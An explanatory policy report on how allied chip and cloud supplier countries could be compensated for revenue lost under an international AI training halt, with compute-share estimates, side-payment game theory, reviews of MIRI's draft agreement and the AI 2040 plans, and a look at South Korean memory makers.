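# Compensating Allied Countries for Chip and Cloud Revenue Lost to an AI Halt

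## What an AI halt would stop and why allies might need to be paid

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a set level of capability. Its supporters fear that companies will otherwise build systems nobody can control. No group of states has adopted such an agreement.

The companies that train the most capable AI systems are mostly American and Chinese, but much of the money they spend goes to suppliers elsewhere, such as a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and two Korean memory companies. These suppliers' governments might agree that a halt makes the world safer and still refuse to join, or join and quietly let their firms keep selling. The standard remedy in treaty-making is a side payment, which is money or another benefit that leaves a state no worse off for joining than for staying out. The payment needed would depend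 on what the halt stops, how much of the country's income comes from those activities, and what the country could get by refusing.

### Training and inference

An AI halt would stop frontier training, which includes the large computing runs that produce the most capable new models and the experiments behind them. In such a run, thousands of processors work for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model. Proposals differ over how much inference they would allow. Inference means running a model that a company has already trained, for example to answer a user. The same chips can largely do both jobs.

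Companies seldom disclose how they divide their computing, and many of the best estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), after R&D took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic, the developer of Claude, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that 2025 computing came to $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60 to 40. The inference figure is less certain because it comes from applying a reported 40% gross margin to $4.5 billion of revenue, which treats every cost of serving customers as computing. R&D's share is higher in newer figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that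 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third, by estimate, on serving customers.

R&D includes much more than the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. A rule against runs above a certain size would therefore directly affect perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing spending. Whether the rest would continue is arguable. A company that may not train a bigger model has little reason to pay for experiments on how to train one, but it might continue some experiments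 to make its permitted models cheaper to run.

Chip suppliers also sell to many buyers that don't train frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, openly available models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see in social media feeds.

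Together, the two sets of estimates give a rough figure for how much computing a halt would affect. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed. Its middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, against 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five divided their computing as OpenAI did, their R&D used between 19% and 26% of the worldwide total. This range relies on estimates for Google and Meta that Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) marks as especially uncertain. It also leaves out Chinese developers and the computing that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's models to their own customers. Including the cloud companies' computing, all of it inference, would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter and lower its R&D share from 50% to 40%.

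### One processor, from the Netherlands to the data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI processors and pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its most expensive machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from Zeiss in Germany. Tokyo Electron in Japan sells equipment that coats silicon wafers with light-sensitive material and develops it after exposure, and other Japanese firms, including Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, sell the wafers. American companies also supply chipmaking equipment.

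TSMC then spends several months turning a wafer into processors. Meanwhile, Nvidia buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. They too buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Nvidia then pays TSMC again to join the processor and memory into one package.

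Nvidia sells the packaged processor, often to Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build it into servers. A cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or CoreWeave buys the servers, puts them in a data centre and rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of the chain, rent nearly all the hardware they use. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, follow a similar route, with the American company Broadcom in Nvidia's place. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

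Two features of this chain matter for compensation. First, each company's price includes what it paid its suppliers, so the rent Anthropic pays covers the cost of the server, which includes the cost of the processor, which includes the cost of the memory. Adding up every company's lost revenue would therefore count the same dollars several times. Second, the equipment makers at the far end of the chain depend more on growth than the companies in the middle. A foundry whose AI orders stay level keeps earning what it earned last year but needs few new machines, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose a large part of their sales even if processor output did not fall.

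### What a government would count as its loss

Revenue is easy to find, but it overstates what a country loses. A hypothetical memory chip maker with sales of 100 pays 25 to foreign suppliers, 15 to domestic suppliers and 10 in wages. That leaves 50 before depreciation on its factory, which it paid for years ago. Of this, 12 goes to tax and 38 to shareholders, with half of the shareholders' money going abroad. If the sales vanish, foreign suppliers lose 25, foreign shareholders lose 19 and the country loses the remaining 56. If its workers and domestic suppliers then find other business worth 15, the country's loss falls to 41.

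In a compensation claim, an economist would use that last figure, the income residents lose after people and equipment have moved to their next-best use. A finance ministry may care most about lost tax, because it has a budget to balance, but the figure already includes that tax, so a claim for 41 plus 12 would count the same money twice. A fall in share prices should not be added either. A company's market value is investors' estimate of all its future profits, so the fall reflects the same loss as the lost profits themselves. Governments will still watch the stock market, since voters and pension funds hold shares, and they can use it to check a claim.

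A chipmaker's loss can be large relative to its sales because most of its costs are for buildings and machines that it buys before it sells anything, and it cannot get that money back when orders stop.

### A formula for lost sales

Before any of these deductions comes an estimate of how much revenue a halt would remove:

*lost revenue = total revenue × share from AI × share tied to the halted activity × share that cannot be resold to other buyers*

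The design of a halt affects the compensation bill far more than any refinement of the accounts could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's chip firms sell $100 billion a year, half of it for AI. A training-only halt stops large training runs and nothing else. If a quarter of the AI sales depend on frontier training, and the firms can redirect 40% of those sales to other buyers, the lost revenue is 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6, or $7.5 billion. If the country keeps 41 cents of each dollar, as in the memory example, it loses about $3.1 billion of income. A hardware shutdown also closes the factories that make AI chips, so the firms lose all $50 billion of AI revenue and the country loses about $20 billion of income.

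The estimates above give a real range only for the third term, about 19% to 26%. That is a share of the chips in use, but suppliers' revenue comes from new sales. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. A user growing that fast bought three quarters of its year-end chips during the year, compared with two thirds for the world as a whole, so its share of new sales was about an eighth higher than its share of the stock. If the other large developers grew as fast, the range for new sales becomes roughly 21% to 29%. A rule that stopped only the final training runs, which take a tenth of R&D spending, would affect 2% or 3% of new sales.

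The fourth term, how much other buyers would take, is harder to estimate. In spring 2026 they seemed likely to take a great deal. Epoch AI described a tight market in which hourly processor rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. But a training-only halt would also free chips that developers already have. If R&D uses a fifth of the world's AI computing, moving all of it to other work would raise capacity for that work by a quarter. That equals two to three months of growth at the 2025 rate, and new chips would compete with installed ones for that long. The effect would be much larger at a company like Anthropic, which uses less than a third of its computing to serve customers and could more than triple that service without buying any more.

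The formula assumes that the firms would still get the same price for whatever they continue to sell. That is doubtful for memory in particular, because manufacturers can shift factory space between HBM and the ordinary memory used in phones and laptops. If AI demand fell, they would make more ordinary memory, and its price would fall too.

The loss would also be spread over time. AI developers have signed long contracts for computing, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion or more. Its customers "can walk at any time," according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Unless the law imposing the halt also released Anthropic from its contracts, the company and its investors would bear the first losses, and suppliers further up the chain would lose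 revenue when contracts ran out or their customers went bankrupt.

### Growth that would not happen

The formula covers only current sales. Suppliers have also built factories to meet sales they expect, and a halt could prevent those sales without reducing current revenue. Suppose a hardware cap, meaning a halt that also limits new AI chips, holds a supplier's AI sales at their current $10 billion a year. Under the formula, the loss is zero. But if the supplier's government had expected sales to grow by 70% in each of the next two years, the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending, it would have expected $17 billion in the first year and $28.9 billion in the second. The shortfall over the two years would be $25.9 billion.

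Recent growth supports such expectations. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppliers' revenue has grown more slowly still, because each generation of chips delivers more computing per dollar.

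There are good reasons to doubt that rapid growth in AI spending would last. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, but said rapid growth after that was not guaranteed. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if total spending more than doubles every year. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI sped up the whole economy.

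This makes it hard to choose a baseline for compensation. Environmental treaties use incremental cost, which is the extra cost of complying with an agreement compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can reliably predict what would have happened to AI chip sales without a halt. A supplier government that wants a large payment can cite the growth of the last two years, while a payer can cite the slumps that followed every earlier chip boom. Payments for lost growth also have no natural end date, whereas payments for lost sales can stop once the workers have found other jobs and the factories have been put to other uses.

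### When a country would join

A country gains by joining if

*safety benefit − cost + payment ≥ payoff from staying out*

with everything measured against a world that has no halt. This is the participation condition. The right-hand side is easy to overlook, and it does much of the work.

The numbers in this example are all invented and could be read as billions of dollars a year. Country A trains frontier models, country B has a small AI industry, and country C makes chips.

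| | Safety benefit | Cost | Net gain inside, before payments | Payoff outside, if the others could go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 25 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 35 | −15 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 65 | 45 | 36 |

This example ignores the last column for now and assumes that the halt collapses unless all three countries join, so any country that refuses gets zero. If all three join, they gain 45 in total, but C loses 15, so it refuses and nobody gains anything. If A pays C 12 and B pays it 8, the net gains become 23, 17 and 5, and all three have a reason to sign. The payments move part of the gain to C without adding to the total. Any combined payment between 15 and 60 could work, because C needs more than 15 to come out ahead and A and B gain only 60 between them.

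### Why the price can exceed the loss

Now suppose that A and B would halt without C. Their halt is less effective, because developers elsewhere can still buy C's chips, but A and B each still come out 15 ahead. C gains 14 in safety from their restraint and loses only 4 in sales, so it comes out 10 ahead without agreeing to any limits. This is free-riding, which means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without sharing its cost. C's net loss from a full halt is still 15, but joining would now also mean giving up that gain of 10, so A and B would have to pay it at least 25.

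The deal is still worth doing, but only barely. Including C makes A better off by 20 and B by 10, so together they can pay C up to 30. If C could have made 16 outside, perhaps by taking over trade that the members had abandoned, A and B would have had to pay it 31 to join, and they would have done better to leave it out.

A and B could threaten to drop the halt unless C joins. If C believed them, its price would fall back to 15, but it has no reason to, because A and B would lose 15 each by carrying out the threat. The economist Scott Barrett built his work on environmental treaties around this problem. No court can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, with threats that its members would want to carry out. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that such a treaty can hold many countries when cooperation would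 gain them little, but tends to hold only a few when the gains from full cooperation are large.

A halt by A and B might be worthless without C, for example if C were the only source of some machine or component. C could not free-ride on such a halt, so the lowest price it could accept would again be 15. But the most it could hold out for would rise from 30 to 60, giving it more to gain from bargaining hard.

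The countries that pay can also be tempted to leave. In the table, B gets 25 by staying in the halt and 26 by leaving, because A and C would keep most of the halt going without it. B therefore won't help pay C, and it needs 1 to stay. A must pay 25 to C and 1 to B, which leaves it with 9 of its original 35. The deal still works because the amounts each country could get by leaving add up to 36, less than the 45 the halt produces. If A could get 10 by leaving, instead of nothing, those amounts would add up to 46, and no division of the 45 would keep all three in.

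Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco modeled the general problem of paying countries to join an agreement in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993). They call a coalition stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In their model, where all countries are alike, stable coalitions are small. The members could use part of their gains to pay outsiders to join, but as the coalition grows, so does the benefit of being outside it, and the original members start to leave. Payments can enlarge the coalition only if some countries commit themselves first, for instance if the original members commit to staying whatever the others do.

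The countries involved in an AI halt would differ from one another, which probably makes side payments more effective. *International Cooperation for Sale* (Barrett, 2001) found that side payments increase cooperation much more when countries differ strongly. Countries that gain a lot from cooperating will join without payment, and those that gain little would not join unpaid, so paying the second group does less to tempt the first to leave. A supplier country with a large chip industry and a modest fear of AI fits the second group fairly well. Whether the first group would be large enough, and frightened enough of AI, to pay is a political question that the models do not settle.

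Payers can also lower a country's price for joining by making it less profitable to stay out. If A and B refused to trade in certain goods with countries outside the halt, and this cost C 8, C's payoff from staying out would drop from 10 to 2 and its price from 25 to 17. This threat also has to be credible, but cutting off a country that makes most of the world's advanced chips would hurt A and B badly.

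## What halt proposals would do to chip demand and what they offer supplier countries

Published halt proposals range from one under which the world would keep building data centres to one that would demolish the chip factories. Three designs cover most of that range. One, a training-only halt, would let companies make, sell and use AI chips for everything except large training runs.

A hardware cap also limits how many new AI chips companies may make or install each year. If the cap is set at last year's output, suppliers lose only sales growth, but if it allows only enough chips to replace worn-out ones, they lose most of their current sales. A hardware shutdown closes the factories that make the chips.

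### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think the halt might have to last for decades and acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign the agreement now.

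Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This limit is low, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times that many operations to train its V3 model, and a data centre with 100,000 H100 processors could reach the limit in under three hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could keep running the models they already have, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The coalition could exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10^24 limit.

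Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, which covers many of the experiments behind a frontier model as well as the final run. This increases the effect on chip sales by moving the affected share from the 2% or 3% estimated for final runs alone towards the 21% to 29% estimated for all R&D.

Under Article VI, factories would keep making AI chips while inspectors tracked each one from the production of its memory and processor to its installation in a data centre. But a factory would have to stop production until its monitoring was ready, so some suppliers could lose sales in the first months even if the agreement later let them sell freely. Members could generally sell AI chips to one another. Because China would be a member, suppliers might gain Chinese customers, but only if Washington also lifted its export controls.

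Equipment makers would do worse, because the draft contains no presumption that members may sell each other the machines for making AI chips. Each sale would need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip stays useful. Members could freely trade equipment for other advanced chips, but the same lithography machine can print phone processors or AI processors. How much of ASML's business needed approval would therefore depend on definitions that the draft leaves to later annexes.

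The Council could also cap total AI chip production at a level that allows for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications." If chips last five years, keeping the stock constant means replacing a fifth of it each year. In 2025, companies bought about two thirds of the AI chips they held at the end of the year. By a rough estimate, a replacement-only cap would therefore cut output to about 30% of its 2025 level, and allowing the stock to grow by a tenth each year would raise that only to about 45%. In the first few years even fewer chips would need replacing, because most of the installed ones are new.

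Two less prominent provisions could reduce chip demand even without a cap. Article VIII restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them, so data-centre owners would lose one of their main reasons to replace chips that still work. Article VII lets inspectors limit the speed or memory bandwidth at which chips run, if that helps them distinguish inference from training. Customers pay extra for high-bandwidth memory, and some might not if they could not use the full bandwidth.

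### What the draft would pay for

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets." None of the fifteen articles or four appendices provides for paying a supplier country or a chipmaker for lost sales.

The draft provides for some other payments. Members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget, so the Netherlands and South Korea would not have to contribute unless they joined the Council. Governments could buy AI chips from their owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. The US government might have to pay for any chips it seized, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

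These purchases would pay the owners of chips that suppliers have already sold. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, all the AI chips in operation at the end of that year would cost between $375 billion and $500 billion. That probably overstates the 2025 bill, since newer chips deliver more computing per dollar, but the stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Much of the money would go to American cloud companies. SK Hynix and TSMC would get none of it, because their customers have already paid them.

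In a separate post on bringing countries into the coalition, MIRI recommends giving members access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Wealthier members would also give lower-income ones technical assistance and share their costs. This is the closest MIRI comes to a side payment, but it would not help the main suppliers, because South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands are all rich and MIRI is concerned here with monitoring costs rather than lost exports. MIRI also proposes funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, but nothing equivalent for chip factory workers.

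### Plan A and its stricter alternatives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would treat chips very differently. The group is a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the paper's main scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan rather than predicting it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

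Plan A begins with a temporary full shutdown, after which data-centre building continues under inspection. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The two governments try to make AI progress come mainly from more computing power rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips, while algorithms are information and spread easily. This could be good for chip suppliers, since a developer that cannot get more out of each chip through better software needs more chips to make the same progress.

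Antoine Buteau's commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes Plan A, under which governments would auction permits, pay citizens a dividend and limit how quickly companies can add computing power and robots. Suppliers could sell more chips as the limit rose, though the auction would probably take some of the money buyers would otherwise have spent on hardware.

A finance ministry would find it hard to forecast exports from this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, complains that Plan A covers only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing use, and how each side could destroy the other's data centres if it accepted the loss of its own, but it gives almost no detail about how the two sides would make decisions. Those decisions would include the yearly limit on new computing, which might be the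 most important one for South Korea or Taiwan.

The same publication includes a shorter scenario, Plan S, which describes a long global pause that supporters hope would gain more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A," but critics expect the pause to collapse eventually and the race to resume. Plan S does not add a ban on chipmaking hardware to its shutdown, an omission one reader criticised. Chip companies could therefore stay in business, but their sales would depend on how much use of existing AI the pause allowed.

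In the forum discussion beneath the announcement, another commenter preferred what they called Plan A*, in which governments would let algorithms improve but slow progress by heavily restricting the supply of computing. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For suppliers, it is nearly the reverse of Plan A, because almost the whole burden of slowing AI would fall on hardware sales.

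### Dismantling the supply chain and buying out its owners

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further. It proposes getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and names Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany as places where the work would have to happen.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested much the same. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large part of the stock of AI chips, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that the know-how was lost. If the agreement later collapsed, the commenter expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again, which would leave time to revive the agreement. A scenario co-author replied that this would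 be a variant of Plan S and plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain a bigger advantage if nobody else had any.

The commenter accepted that compensating the affected companies would be expensive, but doubted that the financial loss would be more than twice the stock-market fall that Plan A itself would cause. The commenter argued that investors have already priced in rapid growth, which Plan A would also end. The figures in this exchange are forum guesses with no financial model behind them, but the replies show what a proper estimate would have to include.

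One reply used interest rates to argue that a 100-year delay should cost investors far more than twice as much as a 10-year delay, unless they discount the future so heavily that most of the value is gone after 10 years. Low real interest rates suggest that they don't. At a real rate of 2%, delaying a payoff by 10 years reduces its present value by 18%, and delaying it by 100 years reduces it by 86%, nearly five times as much. The ratio falls to two only at a rate of about 7%. Plan A also allows a lot of growth during its 10 years, which widens the gap.

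The commenter conceded the point about the long run but not about the first day of trading, because Plan A starts with a full shutdown and investors could not know whether the governments would ever lift it. The commenter now guessed that the initial crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the supply chain. The respondent answered that a 30% chance of dismantling would justify a crash at least 30% as large, but thought the probability was perhaps half that, which would lower the minimum to 15%. On these guesses, dismantling would cause a crash about two to seven times as large as Plan A's.

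A scheme that ties payments to share prices could compensate companies for dismantling that never happens. Suppose dismantling would destroy $1 trillion of market value and investors gave it a 30% chance. Market value would fall by about $300 billion when the halt began, even if the governments never closed a factory. A fund that paid out on that fall would still owe companies about $700 billion if dismantling went ahead.

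A buyout price would also need to reflect who receives the money. In the earlier example of a memory maker with sales of 100, the country loses 56 when those sales vanish. Replacing the shareholders' lost profits would cost 38, but half of the shareholders live abroad, so only 19 would reach the country. Its workers, domestic suppliers and tax office would still be short by 37. If a government let foreign payers buy out its chip company, the country would recover about a third of its loss, unless the government also negotiated compensation for these groups.

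Another reader proposed a more gradual version, in which countries stop producing new lithography machines and then shut down those already in use. This reader thought it would take years, or else "significant payments to motivate companies." None of the commenters said which government would pay, how to value a company such as ASML, or whether its home country could refuse the sale.

### Proposals that are harder to place

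Another proposal is an agreement among middle powers, meaning countries less powerful than the United States and China. Little frontier training happens in those countries, so if members only stopped training at home, their chip companies would lose little revenue. If members also withheld chips and machines from the two superpowers, those companies would lose their biggest customers. The members would then have to share the losses among themselves, because the two countries best able to pay would be the targets of the agreement.

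Two proposals from heads of AI companies are milder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step slowdown in September 2026. Slowing frontier training would postpone chip orders rather than end them, but a supplier that had already built a factory for those orders would lose money while it waited. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before they passed each limit. They could still buy as many chips as they liked, but they would have less reason to buy them for training if they expected to stay at one limit for a long time.

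| Proposal | Closest design | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Training-only halt | It restricts research on better chips, and the Council could turn it into a hardware cap |
| Plan A | Hardware cap | The cap keeps rising after a temporary stop |
| Plan A* | Hardware cap | Frontier training continues, so it is a slowdown |
| Plan S | Training-only halt | The pause could reduce other uses of AI as well |
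| Dismantling the supply chain | Hardware shutdown | It also destroys chips already in use |
| Middle-power agreement | Training-only halt | Members could also withhold chips from outsiders |
| Amodei's slowdown | Training-only halt | It delays training rather than ending it |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Training-only halt | Companies agree to it, and it limits ability rather than operations |

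### Whether suppliers would need to be paid

MIRI argues that countries would accept these costs because they make large sacrifices when they are frightened. *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. A government that considered superintelligence as dangerous as the Nazis would be very unlikely to put chip exports ahead of opposing it. The United States did send Britain and the Soviet Union weapons and food under the Lend-Lease programme, but to help them fight rather than to replace lost trade.

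The argument depends on how many governments are that frightened. MIRI's own essay describes a plausible world in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has serious doubts about building it. In that world, other states and large technology companies range from supportive to openly hostile. Scher and colleagues expect countries with substantial economic and military resources to join only if the agreement serves their economic and security interests. A supplier country that thinks the danger is real but remote could reasonably ask what it would get for giving up one of its largest industries.

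Even a very worried country may demand payment if it expects others to halt without it. In the earlier example, the chipmaking country C needs a payment of 15 if the halt would collapse without it. If C became twice as worried, its safety gain would rise from 20 to 40, which exceeds its cost of 35, and it would join without payment. But if A and B would halt anyway, C needs 25 to join, and doubling its worry lowers that only to 19, because C also places more value on the safety it would get without joining. C would have to be more than five times as worried before it joined without payment.

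Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a halt could work without a particular supplier. MIRI gives founding members and reluctant ones somewhat different reasons to join. In its post on incomplete membership, it warns that a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's caution, which gives a supplier that fears this outcome a strong reason to join without compensation. In the same post, MIRI reassures founders that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker," since a coalition that controls the chips can deter or disrupt projects elsewhere. A supplier that believed this second claim could stay out and let others bear the cost. However, MIRI treats Taiwan and the Netherlands as crucial, so free-riding may be least realistic for them.

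The draft would put pressure on reluctant countries by barring non-members from buying AI chips or the machines to make them, and by allowing the coalition to impose sanctions. Scher and colleagues also describe permission to own and manufacture chips under supervision as a positive incentive to join. That would appeal to a country that has no chips and wants some, but Taiwan already manufactures them, so it would only be promised that it could keep its industry. For Taiwan, the offer helps meet the participation condition only by making it worse to stay out. That can be enough to get a signature, but the government would still have to explain the lost exports at home.

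How well such pressure would work depends on what each supplier controls. TSMC cannot build new production lines without ASML, and ASML cannot build its machines without German mirrors, so a lone holdout could not keep its industry going for long if the others joined. Until then, it could still cause serious trouble by selling to countries outside the coalition.

The design of the halt also changes what a supplier can threaten. Under a training-only halt, members still want chips for permitted uses, so a supplier can threaten to withhold them. Under a hardware shutdown, nobody wants new chips, so that threat is worthless. The supplier can then bargain only over whether it closes its factories, and it also has the most to lose under this kind of halt.

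Besides money, the founders could offer supplier countries seats on the Executive Council. The draft allows the council to admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development," and each member can block its decisions. A seat would give the Netherlands a veto over any cap on chip production and a say in every equipment sale, at no cost to the American or Chinese budget. China would be unlikely to accept a seat for Taiwan. Scher and colleagues instead suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without formally joining, as it does with nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would then probably have to negotiate any compensation through the United States.

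MIRI expects firms at risk of losing business to competitors outside the coalition to lobby their governments against joining. Chipmakers would have a similar motive if a halt reduced their orders. They know what those orders are worth, while the safety benefit is spread over the whole population and hard to measure. Compensation could weaken chipmakers' opposition, even in a country whose government would have signed without it.

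A supplier country that wanted compensation would need to agree on it before signing. Under Article XV, any country that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands or Taiwan could bargain by threatening not to join, but a later threat to leave would be weak because leaving would mean giving up the industry the country was trying to protect.

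## South Korea: memory makers and the slowdown call of September 2026

Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, almost nine times its profit a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The chip division earned 99% of the total. Samsung's profit exceeded Nvidia's latest quarterly profit of about 85 trillion won, Kwon (2026) noted in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다* for the Korean news site iNews24. SK Hynix, which makes little besides memory, made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

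The two chip businesses together earned about 190 trillion won in three months, equal to roughly 30% of South Korea's GDP in an average quarter of 2024. Their combined revenue of about $190 billion exceeded the country's goods exports in an average quarter of that year, which were $171 billion, about a fifth of it from chips. Both comparisons overstate the weight of chips today, because the boom has since raised total output and exports and some of the revenue comes from factories abroad.

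The effect on taxes is just as abrupt. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, shows 11.3 trillion won of income tax for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7.5 trillion for all of 2025 and a tax credit of 2.5 trillion for 2023, when the company made a loss. The government collected about 337 trillion won of national taxes in 2024, so SK Hynix's first-quarter tax equalled more than 3% of a full year's receipts. The company's operating profit has more than doubled since that quarter.

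HBM is the memory most closely tied to AI, and SK Hynix had 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in early 2026. But the boom has spread to memory of every kind. Kwon reported that the average price of a common memory chip for personal computers doubled from $13 in March to $26 in September. The June 2026 results of Micron, the American rival of the two Korean companies, are the clearest evidence of how much of the boom comes from higher prices. Micron's quarterly revenue rose from $9.3 billion to $41.5 billion in a year, while its cost of goods sold rose by only a tenth. If costs are a rough guide to volume, Micron sold slightly more memory at several times the price. A halt could therefore do most of its damage in South Korea by ending the shortage that keeps prices high, even if factories sold nearly as many chips as before.

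### The market reaction of 14 September

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. The following Monday, SK Hynix's shares fell 6.4%, Samsung's 4.1% and TSMC's 1.2% (Park, 2026, *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"*).

Shares in other companies also fell in early trading. The News International's *AI stocks crash as top lab CEOs demand emergency technology slowdown* (2026) listed drops of up to 13.2% for SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, 9.8% for the Japanese memory maker Kioxia and 3.7% for Tokyo Electron. In China, the memory maker CXMT lost 2.7% and the foundry SMIC 1.4%. The AI developer Z.ai dropped as much as 10.5%, but it had also just sold new shares at a discount.

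For a sense of scale, SK Hynix was worth about $1.09 trillion at the price of its American share offering in July, and 6.4% of that is about $70 billion. This is slightly more than the company's operating profit for the third quarter. It is tempting to read it as the market's estimate of what a slowdown would cost, but a share price combines two unknowns:

*fall in value = rise in the probability of a slowdown × share of value that a slowdown would destroy*

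If investors thought a slowdown would destroy half of SK Hynix's value, a 6.4% fall implies that they raised its probability by about 13 percentage points. If they thought it would destroy a fifth, the rise was 32 points. The price alone doesn't show which case is right, or how much risk investors had already priced in before that weekend. Amodei had also proposed a slowdown rather than a halt. A Japanese economist quoted by The News International attributed part of the day's mood to uncertainty in the Middle East.

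The differences between companies are a little more informative, since the same news affected all their shares. TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, yet its shares fell less than a fifth as much as SK Hynix's. One explanation is that memory profits depend more on scarcity, so even a modest drop in demand could bring prices down sharply. But memory shares also tend to swing more than TSMC's on any bad news. If that explains the gap, it is weak evidence about the effects of a halt.

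South Koreans would bear only part of a $70 billion fall. The country's National Pension Service, for example, held about 8% of SK Hynix, so its share of the loss would be around $5.5 billion. If investors expected governments to compensate chip companies, the shares would also fall by less than the true cost of a halt.

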